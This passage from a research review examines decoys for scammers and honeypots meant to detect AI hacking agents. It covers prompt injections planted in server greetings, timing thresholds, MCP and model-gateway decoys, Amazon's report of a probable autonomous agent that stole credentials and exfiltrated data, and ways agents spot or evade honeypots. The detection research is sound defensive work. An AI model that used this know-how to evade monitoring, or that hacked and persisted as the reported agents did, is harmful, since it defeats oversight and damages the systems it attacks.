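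A payment method is also weak evidence of fraud when the other party is openly selling something. LURE never bought a video chat, so some of its 30 "successes" may have been sellers who would have delivered. The app one of the 30 recommended looks more suspicious. It combined adult streams with gambling, rewarded users for recruiting others and asked for permission to install further software, though the researchers found no sign in its code that it installed anything secretly.

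Acharya and colleagues did more to check their labels, sending the accounts to the companies that ran them. X's safety rules had already caught more than 80% of the 11,769 accounts. PayPal found that 163 of the 743 email addresses the team had collected belonged to its customers, and linked 41% of those to fraud or risk. These checks support the view that most of the people who answered the fake pleas were malicious. They also suggest that X already knew about many of them, much as the telephone honeypots mostly recorded large telemarketers whom the public was already reporting. The honeypot was more useful for finding other accounts. X followed links from the reported accounts to more than three million others, which it also acted against.

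### Whether persistence pays

Scammers in these studies revealed payment details much sooner than the romance and investment scammers that Chatterbox met. In the company's email system, scammers in successful conversations gave an account after a median of eight messages and 3.3 days. Those who talked to ScamChatBot did so after a median of one message by email, seven on X and ten on Instagram. The difference makes sense, because someone who claims to recover locked accounts can ask for a fee immediately, while someone who pretends to be in love has to wait. A decoy that stops after 20 messages is probably adequate for account-recovery scams but nearly useless for romance scams.

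Siadati and colleagues conclude that persistence drives success. In their data, conversations that yielded an account averaged 23.4 messages, and the others averaged 6.9. But this gap would appear even if persistence had no effect. A scammer who believes the victim is real both stays longer and names an account, and a conversation that ends after two messages has had little chance to produce one.

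Their evidence that human editing helps is also thin. For 120 days a person could only approve the model's messages, and for the next 34 days a person could also rewrite them. The disclosure rate among scammers who replied was 30.9% in the first period and 34.0% in the second. The share of scammers who replied to the opening message also rose by about three percentage points, though nobody could edit that message, so a difference of this size can arise without editing. Disclosures were slightly lower in the second period as a share of all addresses contacted.

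Puppeteer is the only one of these systems that researchers compared with an alternative under controlled conditions. It tracks which facts it still needs, here the scammer's address and phone number. It classifies each reply as a full answer, a partial answer or an evasion, then gives the language model an instruction for its next message. It asks for information at most twice in a row before making small talk. If it has made no progress after 12 turns, it offers false information about itself to encourage the scammer to share something in return.

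Charnsethikul and colleagues paid volunteers $3 each to play a scammer from Amazon or from an invented gift card company. For each story, the volunteers had 22 conversations with Puppeteer and 22 with an ordinary GPT-3.5 chatbot. Across both stories, Puppeteer obtained addresses in 30 of its 44 conversations and the chatbot in 20 of its 44. Thirty volunteers thought Puppeteer was human, and 20 thought the chatbot was. The researchers say Puppeteer did better on every measure, but it obtained only one more phone number than the chatbot, 19 compared with 18.

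The results suggest that keeping track of unanswered questions helps, but the rates would probably not carry over to real fraud, because the volunteers were following instructions, had a made-up address ready and lost nothing by handing it over.

Eder's corpus allows a rough comparison with human scambaiters. Its median conversation has five messages, against 37 in the collection of human scambaiters' emails that Chen, Wang and Edwards published. Part of this gap is misleading, because 368 of Eder's 903 conversations never got beyond two messages, and a collection of human scambaiting may well omit letters that led nowhere. Among the conversations that did continue, the median was 15. Eder's system was also imitating a victim, an elderly woman in Ohio called Cindy Jenkins, rather than trying to waste scammers' time. Most scammers left when her bank details turned out to be wrong or when they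 got tired of waiting for money.

Short conversations can still be useful for training a classifier. Eder trained a simple word-counting classifier on the email part of the corpus, and it recognized 91% of the scams in the human scambaiters' collection. The same classifier trained on the human collection recognized only 55% of the scams in Eder's. Eder thinks the classifier learned words like "payment" and "beneficiary" from the automated conversations because their language was plainer, while it learned incidental habits like "Mr" and "bless" from the human ones. It is unclear from one corpus whether this would hold for other scams.

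### When the scammer is an AI agent

According to the talk that Wagenseil reports, the scammers were still mostly human, so these results are best read as findings about people. Several would probably change if an AI agent were doing the scamming.

Wasting a scammer's time probably does little harm if the scammer is a language model. Fulcrum's *Using Large Language Models to Disrupt Scammers in Southeast Asia* describes a fake elderly author who kept a fake publisher's sales representative on the phone for an hour by talking about his manuscript. A human scammer can't spend that hour on a real victim, but a language model can hold many conversations at once for very little money. Chatterbox's model cost about $2 a day at its busiest. At that rate, all seven weeks would have cost around $100, or less than 20 cents for each scammer it engaged. An operator running scams with a similar model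 would presumably pay about as much.

Charnsethikul and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that operators may be using stolen computers and not care about waste. They reply that resources the decoy ties up still can't be used to defraud someone else. That is true if the operator has a fixed supply of something, such as phone numbers or social media accounts, but much less so if the operator can easily rent or steal more computing power.

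Questioning may work better on an AI agent than on a person. Of ScamChatBot's 450 scammers, 207 expressed resentment before they left, and some made threats. A language model doesn't get tired, though its harness may limit the number of messages or include instructions to abandon unpromising targets. A decoy could therefore ask for the same fact several times, or ask every visitor the same questions and compare the answers. Puppeteer's list of unanswered questions would suit this well. Chatterbox's selfies and invented hobbies might matter less, unless the operator has told the agent to check for them. None of these studies tested its decoy on counterparts known to be AI agents, so this is conjecture.

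Some signals, such as a quick reply, would mean very little coming from an automated scammer. In the company's email system, a quick reply suggested interest, because scammers who eventually named an account replied after a median of 2.4 hours and the others after 6.9. But of the 156 scammers who answered ScamChatBot by email, 48 sent their first reply within a second. These replies were prepared messages with further instructions or a link to an outside site, so a scammer's software can reveal something useful in its first message, without the decoy having to build rapport or persist.

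Human review would also become a bigger handicap. A person checked every message that LURE and the company's email system sent, and Yao and colleagues limited their study to just over 50 conversations for that reason. This is manageable when the scammer is a person who takes hours to reply. Against an operator running thousands of agents, it would waste the reviewers' time instead of the scammer's.

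## Telling an AI agent from a script or a person

Most of the scambaiting systems treated whoever wrote to them as a person. A decoy meant to measure AI agents has to tell them apart from both scripts and people. A script runs its commands quickly but doesn't understand what the server prints. A person understands the text but needs several seconds to read it and type an answer. An LLM agent should understand the text and answer almost as fast as a script. If so, a decoy can recognize an agent by asking something that takes understanding and timing the reply.

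### Palisade's two tests

Reworr and Volkov built their server from Cowrie and changed the default accounts and standard replies that can reveal a honeypot. They put it at ten internet addresses in several countries and listed it on Shodan and Censys, two search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines. Some addresses had inviting domain names, such as gov-defense-dev.il.

The researchers planted instructions in the greeting that appears after login, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. The greeting started like an ordinary Linux notice, followed by a message in which "Sam" asked the LLM to return the command "cat8193" before continuing with its task. In trials on the researchers' own agents, this "important message" style had worked better than the older trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. The agents were also more likely to carry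 out a harmless extra step than to reveal their operator's instructions. The researchers therefore put the request for the secret command first, and only visitors who entered it were then asked for a poem about their purpose.

To set a time threshold, the researchers measured agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered planted instructions about as quickly as they sent ordinary commands. They chose 1.7 seconds, though they have also described the threshold as about 1.5. A visitor who acted on the planted text counted as a "potential" agent, and one who also replied within the threshold counted as "confirmed". Speed alone could not have distinguished agents from scripts, because about 96% of all interactions with the decoy took less than 1.5 seconds and nearly all of those visitors were presumably scripts.

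Only one of the eight potential agents in the first three months also responded fast enough to be confirmed. It followed the planted message and took 1.6 seconds on average to respond, but did not reveal its instructions. It would meet a limit of 1.7 seconds but not one of 1.5, so the only confirmed detection depends on the exact limit chosen. In another session, the visitor also followed the planted message but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought this was probably a person playing along.

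Palisade kept the decoy running, and Reworr and Volkov had recorded more than ten million attempts by February 2025 and more than 16 million by December. The total for early 2026 comes from a report on detecting AI hackers that Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

| Date | Attempts | Potential agents | Of these, confirmed | Potential agents per million attempts |
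|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | not given | 7.4 |
| After three months | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1 | 1.0 |
| February 2025 | 10,832,565 | 8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 3 | under 0.7 |

There were fewer separate visitors than detections in the table. Six of the eight detections on the February list came from two neighbouring addresses, which looks like one person or organisation returning, so there may have been only three visitors. The 14 detections on the December list came from seven addresses. The label for a visitor from Singapore also went from "potential" in February to "confirmed" in December, though both lists recorded a single attempt, so the researchers had presumably changed either the rule or their reading of the log.

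### One mistake in a million

Let *N* be the number of attempts, *p* the share of them that AI agents make, *s* the share of agents that the test catches and *f* the false positive rate. The number of attempts that the test labels as AI agents should then be about

*N* × (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

If no AI agent visited, *p* is zero, and an *f* of one in a million would still produce 8.13 labels on average, enough to account for all eight detections. If *f* is one in ten million, mistakes account for only about 0.8 of the eight, so most of the detections are real.

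An error rate this small is very hard to measure. By a standard rule of thumb, a test that raises no false alarms on *n* known non-agents could still have a false positive rate *f* of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that *f* is below one in ten million, researchers would need 30 million attempts that they knew did not come from AI agents, all on a server with planted text. Honeypot logs from before LLMs existed can't supply these attempts, because those servers had no planted text.

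The argument for a low error rate therefore has to come from how the test works. Scripts can't answer the planted question, so almost all mistakes must come from people, who are a tiny part of the traffic. *Ghost Without Shell* (Valeros, Sladić and Garcia, 2026) recorded 177,622 successful logins to eleven honeypots in 15 days. In 99.23% of them, the visitor never opened an interactive session, where somebody types commands one after another. Only 0.10% were interactive.

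If the same share held for Palisade's 8.13 million attempts, about 8,000 would have been interactive. One mistake per million attempts would then mean that one in a thousand of those visitors played along with a strange message, which seems plausible for a population of hackers, students and security researchers. The comparison is loose, because many of Palisade's attempts were probably failed logins and some scripts also open interactive sessions. Both would leave fewer people, so a larger share of them would have to play along to produce the same error rate.

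Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that honeypot alerts have close to no false positives, since a honeypot has no legitimate users. This applies at most to the judgement that a visitor is suspicious, not to the judgement that the visitor is an AI.

### What the timing test adds

The timing test is meant to exclude people who play along with the planted text. Suppose one person in a hundred acts on that text, and one in a hundred replies to such a message within 1.7 seconds. If the two were independent, one person in 10,000 would pass both tests.

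The two tests are probably not independent. Reworr and Volkov's paper shows the secret command and its answer, so anyone who has read it can pass both tests by pasting the reply at once or having a script send it. If half of the people who act on the text already know it, about one person in 200 passes both, which is 50 times as many as if the tests were independent.

Missed agents can also share a cause. A large model that reasons at length before each step is slow, and it is probably also better at noticing that a message in a server's greeting did not come from the model's operator. Fast models that are easily misled are therefore more likely to be labelled "confirmed", but defenders have more reason to worry about slower models that are harder to mislead.

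### Visitors who don't fit the scheme

Some people paste a server's output into a chatbot and copy back the command it suggests. The chatbot may follow text planted in that output, and the person may pass on its answer without thinking. Someone working this way answers correctly but slowly, like the visitor with the ten-second gaps, and the log doesn't show whether a chatbot was involved.

This mix of human and LLM work is probably common. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 study, found that penetration testers (people who break into systems to find their weaknesses) already use LLM tools widely. Of those surveyed, 85.0% would keep a human involved even if the tools could do the whole job, though criminals may care less about supervision. The study also found that testers who used the same LLM set-up tended to converge on the same lines of attack, so a log can look like a model's work even when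 a person made many of the decisions.

Scripts can also use an LLM. In 2025, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Russian state-sponsored hackers attacked Ukrainian targets with LAMEHUG, malware that gets its commands from an LLM while it runs. If a program like this never sends the server's output back to the LLM, text planted in a decoy has no effect on it, and it looks like an ordinary script in the decoy's records. A different program might send any output it didn't recognize to an LLM, once, and run the reply. It could pass both of Palisade's tests without being an agent that chooses its own steps toward a goal. An agent can also write a script and run it against thousands of servers, in which case only the script connects to the decoy.

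*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, calls one version of this problem a "behavioural twin". Its evaluation included an agent and an ordinary program that ran the same script with the same pattern of connections, so any rule based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. The study's detector could separate them because it ran on the agent's computer, where it could observe the connection to an LLM service. A honeypot cannot observe that connection because it is at the other end of the attack.

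A more ordinary difficulty is that some agents respond slowly. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues logged, the model Kimi-K3 left roughly four to nine seconds between most of its requests. It was writing a short paragraph each time, which takes longer than a one-word answer, but a 1.7-second rule would still have classed it as a person. A ten-second threshold would catch this agent, but it would also misclassify a person who types "Washington" in five seconds.

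Changing the task may work better than changing the threshold. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest presenting more text than a person could read quickly. An agent that takes 20 seconds to find a password on page 40 of a manual is slower than GPT-4o was in Palisade's trials, but still much faster than a human reader. A person with a chatbot could be nearly as fast, so the test would show that an LLM had read the manual, but not that it was acting alone.

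### How a flat count can hide growth

Agents trained to resist prompt injection may also ignore planted text. Pasquini and colleagues tried the "important message" style of prompt injection on five current models, which they had set to attack a decoy. The message asked each agent to post the name of its model and harness to a specific address on the server. In 30 runs, the agents posted something 27 times, but never their own model's name. They sent empty messages, placeholders or a false name that the message itself had supplied.

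The researchers also read what the agents wrote while attacking, excluding runs where the lab machine's name had revealed the trap. In all 21 remaining runs, the agent called the message a prompt injection, and in 12 of them it went on to call the server a honeypot or a trap.

Palisade's method can still be useful when agents recognize the trick. The posts still suggested that something was reading the text, because an ordinary script would not have followed the request. But the agents also told their operators about the trick. An operator who receives such a report can avoid that server and instruct later agents to ignore similar messages, so a planted message may work once and then stop working for everyone the operator shares the report with.

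Other agents may leave before they reach the message. *Rouxii* (2026) includes cases in which AI penetration testers identified Cowrie as a honeypot because it accepted implausible usernames or rejected a standard option of a common command. Pasquini and colleagues report that the Rouxii agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed clues to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't. An operator can therefore make an agent much harder to catch by adding a few lines to its instructions. Most of Valeros and colleagues' visitors sent single commands without opening an interactive session. An agent that does this normally never sees the greeting, though it would still see text planted in a command's output.

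All of this lowers *s*, the share of agents that the test catches. Suppose ten agents visit one year and half of them act on the planted text, then a hundred visit the next year and only 5% do. The decoy records five agents in both years, even though ten times as many visited in the second.

Palisade's count stayed at 14 between December 2025 and early 2026, while more than four million further attempts arrived. Mittelsteadt and colleagues interpret the low totals as a sign that hacking agents are not yet a significant force, but warn that the decoy captured only a narrow subset of attacks. Without an estimate of *s*, the totals don't support even that cautious interpretation, because they would be about as low if many agents had come and ignored the message as if few had come.

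Researchers could estimate *s*, the share of visiting agents that the decoy detects, by regularly testing it with their own agents, using current models and harnesses. If that share halves while the number of outside agents detected stays flat, the number visiting has roughly doubled, provided that they resemble the test agents. Rewriting the planted text when it stops working would restore detections but make later counts hard to compare with earlier ones, unless the old and new versions ran side by side for a while. Correcting for agents that never visit is a separate sampling problem.

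### Signals that don't need obedience

A honeypot can sometimes detect an LLM without getting it to follow a planted instruction. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques for detecting or disrupting hacking agents, most of which work without prompt injection. Researchers can also just watch what a visitor does.

Adapting to errors is a possible sign of an AI agent, because a simple script repeats itself or stops when a command fails. An article summarised on daily.dev describes a web decoy that received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one address on the anonymity network Tor. The visitor switched between several tools, took fake credentials from comments in the page's code and changed strategy partway through. This suggests an AI agent, but a competent person with a few scripts might have left a similar log. It was also only one session, and nobody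 independently established what the visitor was.

The security company Sophos recorded the same behaviour in an agent doing harmless work. When security software blocked the agent from downloading Python, it tried variations of the command and then a different download tool. Sophos notes that changing method after a block used to distinguish an active attacker from a simple script, but benign agents now do it routinely. Adaptation is therefore still decent evidence against a simple script, but it doesn't distinguish an agent from a person and is no longer good evidence of malice.

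Caution may be another sign of an AI agent. In *Stinging the Swarm* (2026), a test with a decoy industrial controller, attacking agents read a value before trying to change one in all 2,400 sessions. About nine in ten of their write commands contained the same number, 65,535, the largest that would fit. But a careful engineer would also read first, and a script can do so every time. All the sessions came from one exercise, so their uniformity may reflect how the red team (the people playing the attackers) set up its agents more than how agents behave in general.

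The best-tested signals come from websites. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six LLM agents and several older kinds of bot to nine decoy sites. They could distinguish every agent from humans and from the other agents by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot. However, the researchers' human examples came from their own computers, a narrow sample of the machines people use.

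*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found browser details less helpful, because several agents could share the same ones. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated the study's seven agents from people booking flights, shopping and using a forum. The study's system detected all seven agents, while bot detection from the internet company Cloudflare detected one. In both studies, the researchers knew in advance which visits came from agents, and the agents were doing ordinary tasks rather than attacking anything.

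Typing patterns could help a decoy server like Palisade's tell people from agents, even though it has no mouse movements to record. In an interactive login, each keystroke usually reaches the server separately, and Cheswick's group recognized Berferd partly by his typing speed and errors. An agent normally sends a whole command at once, as does a person who pastes one. But a visitor who types "Washington" unevenly and makes a correction partway through is almost certainly a person, however quickly the answer arrives.

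Mittelsteadt and colleagues think that reliable classification will probably require several signals, and note that most proposed signals have not been tested against advanced agents that try to evade detection. Combining signals helps only to the extent that their errors differ. For example, a skilled person with a chatbot and a few scripts could answer the planted question, adapt to errors and switch tools, and so show three seemingly separate signs of being an AI agent.

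## Decoys built to attract AI agents

Palisade's login server recorded 14 possible AI agents in more than 21 million attempts. An agent has no particular reason to choose such a server over millions of others, and most of the traffic comes from scripts that guess passwords. Since 2025, several teams have instead built decoys that imitate resources AI systems use, such as MCP servers, model gateways and files containing keys to AI services.

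### What thieves want from AI systems

An MCP server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's description and required inputs, to any program that connects. These tools may have access to a company's database, files or internal programs. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, describes a server without a password as a "machine-readable menu of everything an agent can touch". It found scanners searching the whole internet for such servers. The scanners also tried to fetch the settings and credential files that coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor keep in a programmer's folders.

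A model gateway passes requests from a company's programs to the AI models it uses, so it often holds the keys to several AI services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on the gateway LiteLLM, along with credential theft and cryptocurrency mining on other people's machines. A thief can use stolen keys to run AI models at the victim's expense, which security companies call LLMjacking.

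Early decoys of this kind caught little. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, deployed an open MCP server, one that required a key, and one that imitated a programmer's machine with an exposed key. *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (mbgsec, 2025) quotes GreyNoise's finding that no MCP-specific attacks appeared on any of them. mbgsec found it strange that even security companies' routine scans were missing. If harmless scanners had not found the decoys either, the lack of attacks is weak evidence of how many attackers would have been interested.

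Pillar Security ran decoy AI systems for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026 and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, according to Cohen and Fogel (2026). Part of this traffic came from a criminal marketplace for access to other people's AI systems. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate group searching for MCP servers, the news site Techzine reports. Different companies ran different decoys, so these results can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but they suggest that attackers began to take MCP servers seriously around the start of 2026.

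### From connecting to stealing

Security researchers ran another open MCP decoy between May and July 2026. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, a summary credited to the threat-sharing service AlienVault OTX, reports that about 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 of them communicated using MCP, and 24 went on to exploit it. Nineteen of the 24 searched for credentials, and four tried to break out of the container, the sealed-off environment in which the server appeared to run.

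None of these figures is a count of AI agents. A simple script can send the few standard messages that open an MCP connection, so the 596 sources may have been almost entirely scanners. Even the 24 that attacked could have been people or scripts. The decoy did measure well how many of the sources that used the protocol went on to attack something, which was only 4%.

The 24 sources produced 628 shell commands, 255 file reads and 248 lookups in a fake store of secrets, an average of about 47 of these actions per source. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with so few attackers, a handful of busy ones could account for most of the increase.

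Someone later tried three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, and in two cases used them to call models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The thieves apparently wanted computing power at least as much as data.

A script can carry out a theft like this from start to finish. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers that offered files of fake Amazon credentials, known as canary tokens. Over six days, a visitor using six Google Cloud machines stole 53 of these tokens and tried each on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds. The visitor's one script worked through a list of likely file names, including several used by AI coding tools.

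The script also misidentified itself. A program that visits a website normally sends a short label naming itself, but this one cycled through 43 to 473 false labels per run. Many belonged to real AI services, such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot and GrokBot. A researcher who counted AI visitors by their labels would have recorded this one script as dozens of AI systems.

### Amazon's ninefold rise

Amazon has much more data than any of these projects. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, published findings from the MadPot honeypot network on 3 December 2026. The network now has tens of thousands of decoys and records nearly two billion interactions a day.

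Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems rose from about 680,000 to 6.2 million between the first and third quarters of 2026. Over the same period, attempts against all the other technologies that Amazon tracks rose by about 80%, according to Sugue. This difference makes it less likely that Amazon had simply added decoys of every kind, or that scanning had increased everywhere, because either change should have raised both figures by similar proportions.

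Other explanations are possible. Amazon may have added AI decoys faster than other decoys. Attackers also had more flaws to try, since nearly half of the exploits aimed at AI systems in 2026 used flaws that became public that year. A scanner that tries ten flaws on each server makes ten times as many attempts as one that tries a single flaw, so attempts can rise even if the number of attackers doesn't. The 6.2 million attempts in a quarter also amount to only about 67,000 a day, or roughly one in 30,000 of the interactions that MadPot records.

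Attackers also found new decoys faster. The median time before a new decoy received its first exploit aimed at AI systems fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, when one decoy was first contacted after only 87 seconds. Researchers can therefore change a decoy's bait, put it online at a new address and expect a result the same day, which makes controlled comparisons much easier to run.

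### The visitor that took 94 actions

Amazon's best candidate for an AI attacker is a single visitor to a decoy MCP server. The server offered fake tools that appeared to retrieve cloud credentials and run commands. The visitor asked for the list of tools, and within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions it used the right one to steal fake credentials. It tested them within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection to the machine.

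Over the next 12.7 minutes, the visitor carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. It set up scheduled jobs to preserve its access, mapped storage and user accounts, and requested a key for Bedrock. It also tried five ways of getting synthetic data out of the decoy, switching methods when one failed. Amazon concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* ("The hacker's profession is also under threat from automation") that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart. The longest pauses lasted between 30 and 68 seconds and coincided with changes of tactics. According to Antipov, Amazon argues that a script could have worked at a similar speed but could not have used tools it had never encountered.

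A person reading the tool list for the first time could not have responded in 348 milliseconds. That is also surprisingly fast for an LLM. Palisade's first confirmed agent took 1.6 seconds on average to respond, and Kimi-K3 usually took between four and nine seconds. A small model on fast hardware might respond that quickly, and so might a script that searches the list for words like "credential" or "secret" and calls any tool that matches.

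Amazon's point about unfamiliar tools is weaker for an MCP server than it would be for an ordinary server, where a script would have to know each program's commands in advance. An MCP server describes its tools in a standard form that any program can read. If the tool needed no inputs, or only obvious ones, a few lines of code would be enough to use it.

Several of the other signs don't distinguish an agent from a script either. A tested script makes no syntax errors, and the script that hrbrmstr caught also tried its stolen keys within ten seconds. A programmer can write a script that tries five ways to send data out, one after another, until one works, so trying all five isn't necessarily adaptation.

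The long pauses are the hardest part to explain if the attacker was a script, since a script has no need to stop for a minute before changing tactics. An LLM might well take that long to work out what to do next, and so might a person who runs a prepared tool, looks at the results and starts another. The average pace doesn't rule out a person working this way, because 94 actions in 12.7 minutes is one every eight seconds. Without the very short gaps, the average interval was about 11 seconds, which is enough time to paste a command.

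An autonomous agent seems the most likely explanation, because it accounts for the fast start, the pauses and the range of work without a separate explanation for each. The main alternative is a person using scripts or an LLM assistant, and "moderate confidence" seems about right. Faisal reports that Amazon conceded a carefully written script could be as fast.

A better-designed tool list could have given a clearer answer. Suppose a tool called "get_credentials" is described as no longer working and replaced by a tool called "archive". A script that searches for keywords would probably call "get_credentials", while a visitor that understands the description would call "archive". If the decoy varied the names and descriptions between visits, nobody could prepare a script for them in advance. This test needs no planted instruction, so an agent's training against prompt injection would not interfere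 with it. It would not exclude a person with an LLM assistant.

### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

The rise to 6.2 million is in attacks on AI systems, whoever carried them out. Only the 94 actions, all from a single visitor, concern a probable attack by an AI system. News reports put the two figures side by side, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that millions of AI agents are attacking servers.

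An intruder stole credentials from Sekoia's decoy Flowise server and tried to misuse its agent. This was an attack on an AI system, but a person could have done all of it by hand. The same is true of a visitor who tried to write false tool descriptions onto one of Amazon's decoy MCP servers in August 2026. The descriptions contained hidden instructions for any agent that read them, including orders to send credentials to an outside server and to hide the message from the user. Amazon thought the visitor was testing the method. No agent read the instructions, and the visitor deleted the files afterwards.

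Some attacks combine both kinds. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed LLMs to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency.

| Observation | Was an AI system the target? | Was the visitor an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 million exploit attempts on MadPot | Yes | Unknown |
| 24 sources that exploited the 2026 MCP decoy | Yes | Unknown |
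| Intruder on Sekoia's Flowise server | Yes | Unknown |
| Thief of hrbrmstr's 53 credentials | Yes, access to AI models | No, a script |
| Author of the false tool descriptions | Yes, agents that might read them | Unknown |
| Visitor that took 94 actions | Yes, an MCP server | Probably |
| Agent team on an exposed model server | Yes, as a source of computing power | Yes |

The last row is the most promising for measurement. One of Amazon's decoys imitated a server that runs an LLM, and an attacker used it to direct a team of AI agents. Their tasks included guessing passwords, looking for open ports and brainstorming cryptocurrency frauds. The operator had set up a chat channel where the agents could share scan results and ask each other what to do next.

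A decoy normally lets researchers observe only the commands an agent sends. If the decoy poses as an LLM and an operator uses it as the agent's model, researchers also receive the agent's instructions and relevant history. The harness has to send these with each request because an LLM does not retain earlier ones.

Amazon has evidence of this from a second case. CJ Moses reports on the company's security blog that, between 3 October and 5 November 2026, MadPot decoys received requests in which agents included their operating memory from criminal campaigns. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. They presumably sent their memory because they mistook the decoys for part of the system they relied on.

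Requests sent to a decoy model are far better evidence than response times, because they can show that an agent is at work, what its operator asked for and what it has already done to other targets. But operators who pay for a model, or run one on their own computers, have no reason to send anything to a stranger's server. Decoy models will therefore mostly catch operators who steal computing power or are careless about where they get it. The decoy also has to return answers good enough to keep the agents working, so somebody must write them or run a real LLM.

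### Keeping an agent interested

A fake MCP server is easier to make plausible than a fake computer. A visitor who logs in to a Linux machine knows roughly what files and programs to expect, but has less idea what tools to expect on an MCP server, because they differ between companies. The designer can name the tools after routine internal services and have most of them refuse access. A refusal looks like ordinary security, and the decoy still records what the visitor asked for.

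The bait also has to hold up when tested. Amazon's visitor and hrbrmstr's script both tested their stolen keys within ten seconds, so a made-up string would soon have exposed the decoy. A canary token at least records what the thief tried to do with it.

Longer visits require more convincing replies, which an LLM can help provide by inventing web pages or files as the visitor requests them. In *Honeyval*'s laboratory tests, most of the hacking agents sent more requests to LLM-based decoys than to one with fixed rules.

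A decoy that draws more requests yields more data, but it is not necessarily more convincing. An agent may send extra requests because it believes the server is real, because the server keeps producing new pages, or because it wants to check something that looks odd. In a laboratory, researchers can tell these reasons apart by reading what the agent wrote while it worked, but on the open internet they would have only the requests.

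An LLM also makes each reply slower and more expensive. A decoy could limit the cost by giving every visitor fixed replies at first and using an LLM only once a visitor tried to steal something. Only 24 of the 596 sources that spoke the 2026 MCP decoy's protocol went on to exploit it, so on those figures, about 96% of such visitors would never trigger the LLM. Fixed opening replies would also keep the timing of the first few exchanges comparable between visitors.

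Tracebit, which supplied the canary tokens for hrbrmstr's decoys, has built a test range called the Deception Factory, where it tries out decoys on current AI agents under repeatable conditions. Tracebit scores techniques by whether they stop an agent or only slow it down, which suits a company that sells defences. Researchers studying agents may prefer a decoy that does neither, because an agent that gives up stops producing evidence.

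Agents can already recognize common decoys, and Rouxii recognized them far more reliably when its instructions described what to look for. MCP decoys may be harder to recognize for now because fewer people have studied them.

Some decoys from 2026, including AgentSnare and AgentTrap, adapt to the visitor. In general, an adaptive decoy chooses what to show next based on what the visitor has done so far. A visitor that looks for cloud keys might find more keys, while one that reads source code might find more programs. This could keep an agent engaged longer than a fixed set of files would, and make the trap harder to detect by comparing two visits.

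Adapting the decoy to each visitor also makes the results harder to interpret. If an agent opens one research file by chance and the decoy responds by offering 20 more, the log will show an agent that spent most of its visit on research, even though the decoy's response was most of the reason. Two agents with identical instructions could leave very different records because of their first choice. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing every visitor the same bait at first, measuring preferences only at that stage, and then choosing at random which visitors get the adaptive version.

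## Identifying the model and software behind an agent

A decoy can keep an agent busy for an hour without revealing which model chose the agent's actions or which harness carried them out. Researchers who knew both could follow a model or harness from one attack to the next, see how quickly attackers adopt new releases, and test defences against the software attackers use. They could also choose more realistic test agents when estimating how many visitors a decoy misses. Knowing the model and harness would not reveal the person or organisation behind an attack.

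Most ways of identifying a model involve questioning it. LLMmap, for example, sends an application eight prepared questions and compares the answers with those of known models. A decoy can't do this, because the agent takes its instructions from its operator and the decoy sees only what the agent sends. But the defender controls what the agent finds on the server, and Pasquini and colleagues' method relies on that control.

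### Making the agent fill in a form

They call their decoys shibboleth traps, after a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of "shibboleth" revealed where they came from. An agent can get what it wants from a shibboleth trap only by doing something that reveals information about it. The fake MCP server with the substation keys, described earlier, sets two such conditions.

To connect to the honeypot, an agent must name its model. The honeypot requires agents to support sampling, an optional MCP feature that lets a server request text from the visitor's own model, and to state which model will write that text. It rejects malformed names, obvious placeholders and the names of certain old models. The error message explains the required format but never includes an example of a valid name, because agents copy the example.

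Once connected, the agent can ask for a site's keys, and the server responds with three writing tasks: an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Each text must be reasonably long and can't repeat an earlier one. The server sends the keys once it has accepted all three. Many real companies require similar paperwork, so the request seems more tedious than suspicious. In one run, Kimi-K3 identified itself as an old Gemini model, and its log entry was the only useful evidence of which model it really was.

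Two other traps work similarly. One is a help desk that uses A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, and requires every message to name the model and harness that sent it. The other is a login server that runs some commands only for visitors who name both. It rejects the first two complete answers to see what the agent tries next.

The compulsory field obtained the true model name in 14 of 15 runs, whereas the prompt injection described earlier never obtained it.

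### How much one answer reveals

Pasquini and colleagues define the discriminative power of a request as the average difference between the inputs that two configurations would give it, where a configuration is a model together with its harness. For configurations A and B, they measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is

½ × Σ |*P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) − *P*<sub>B</sub>(*x*)|,

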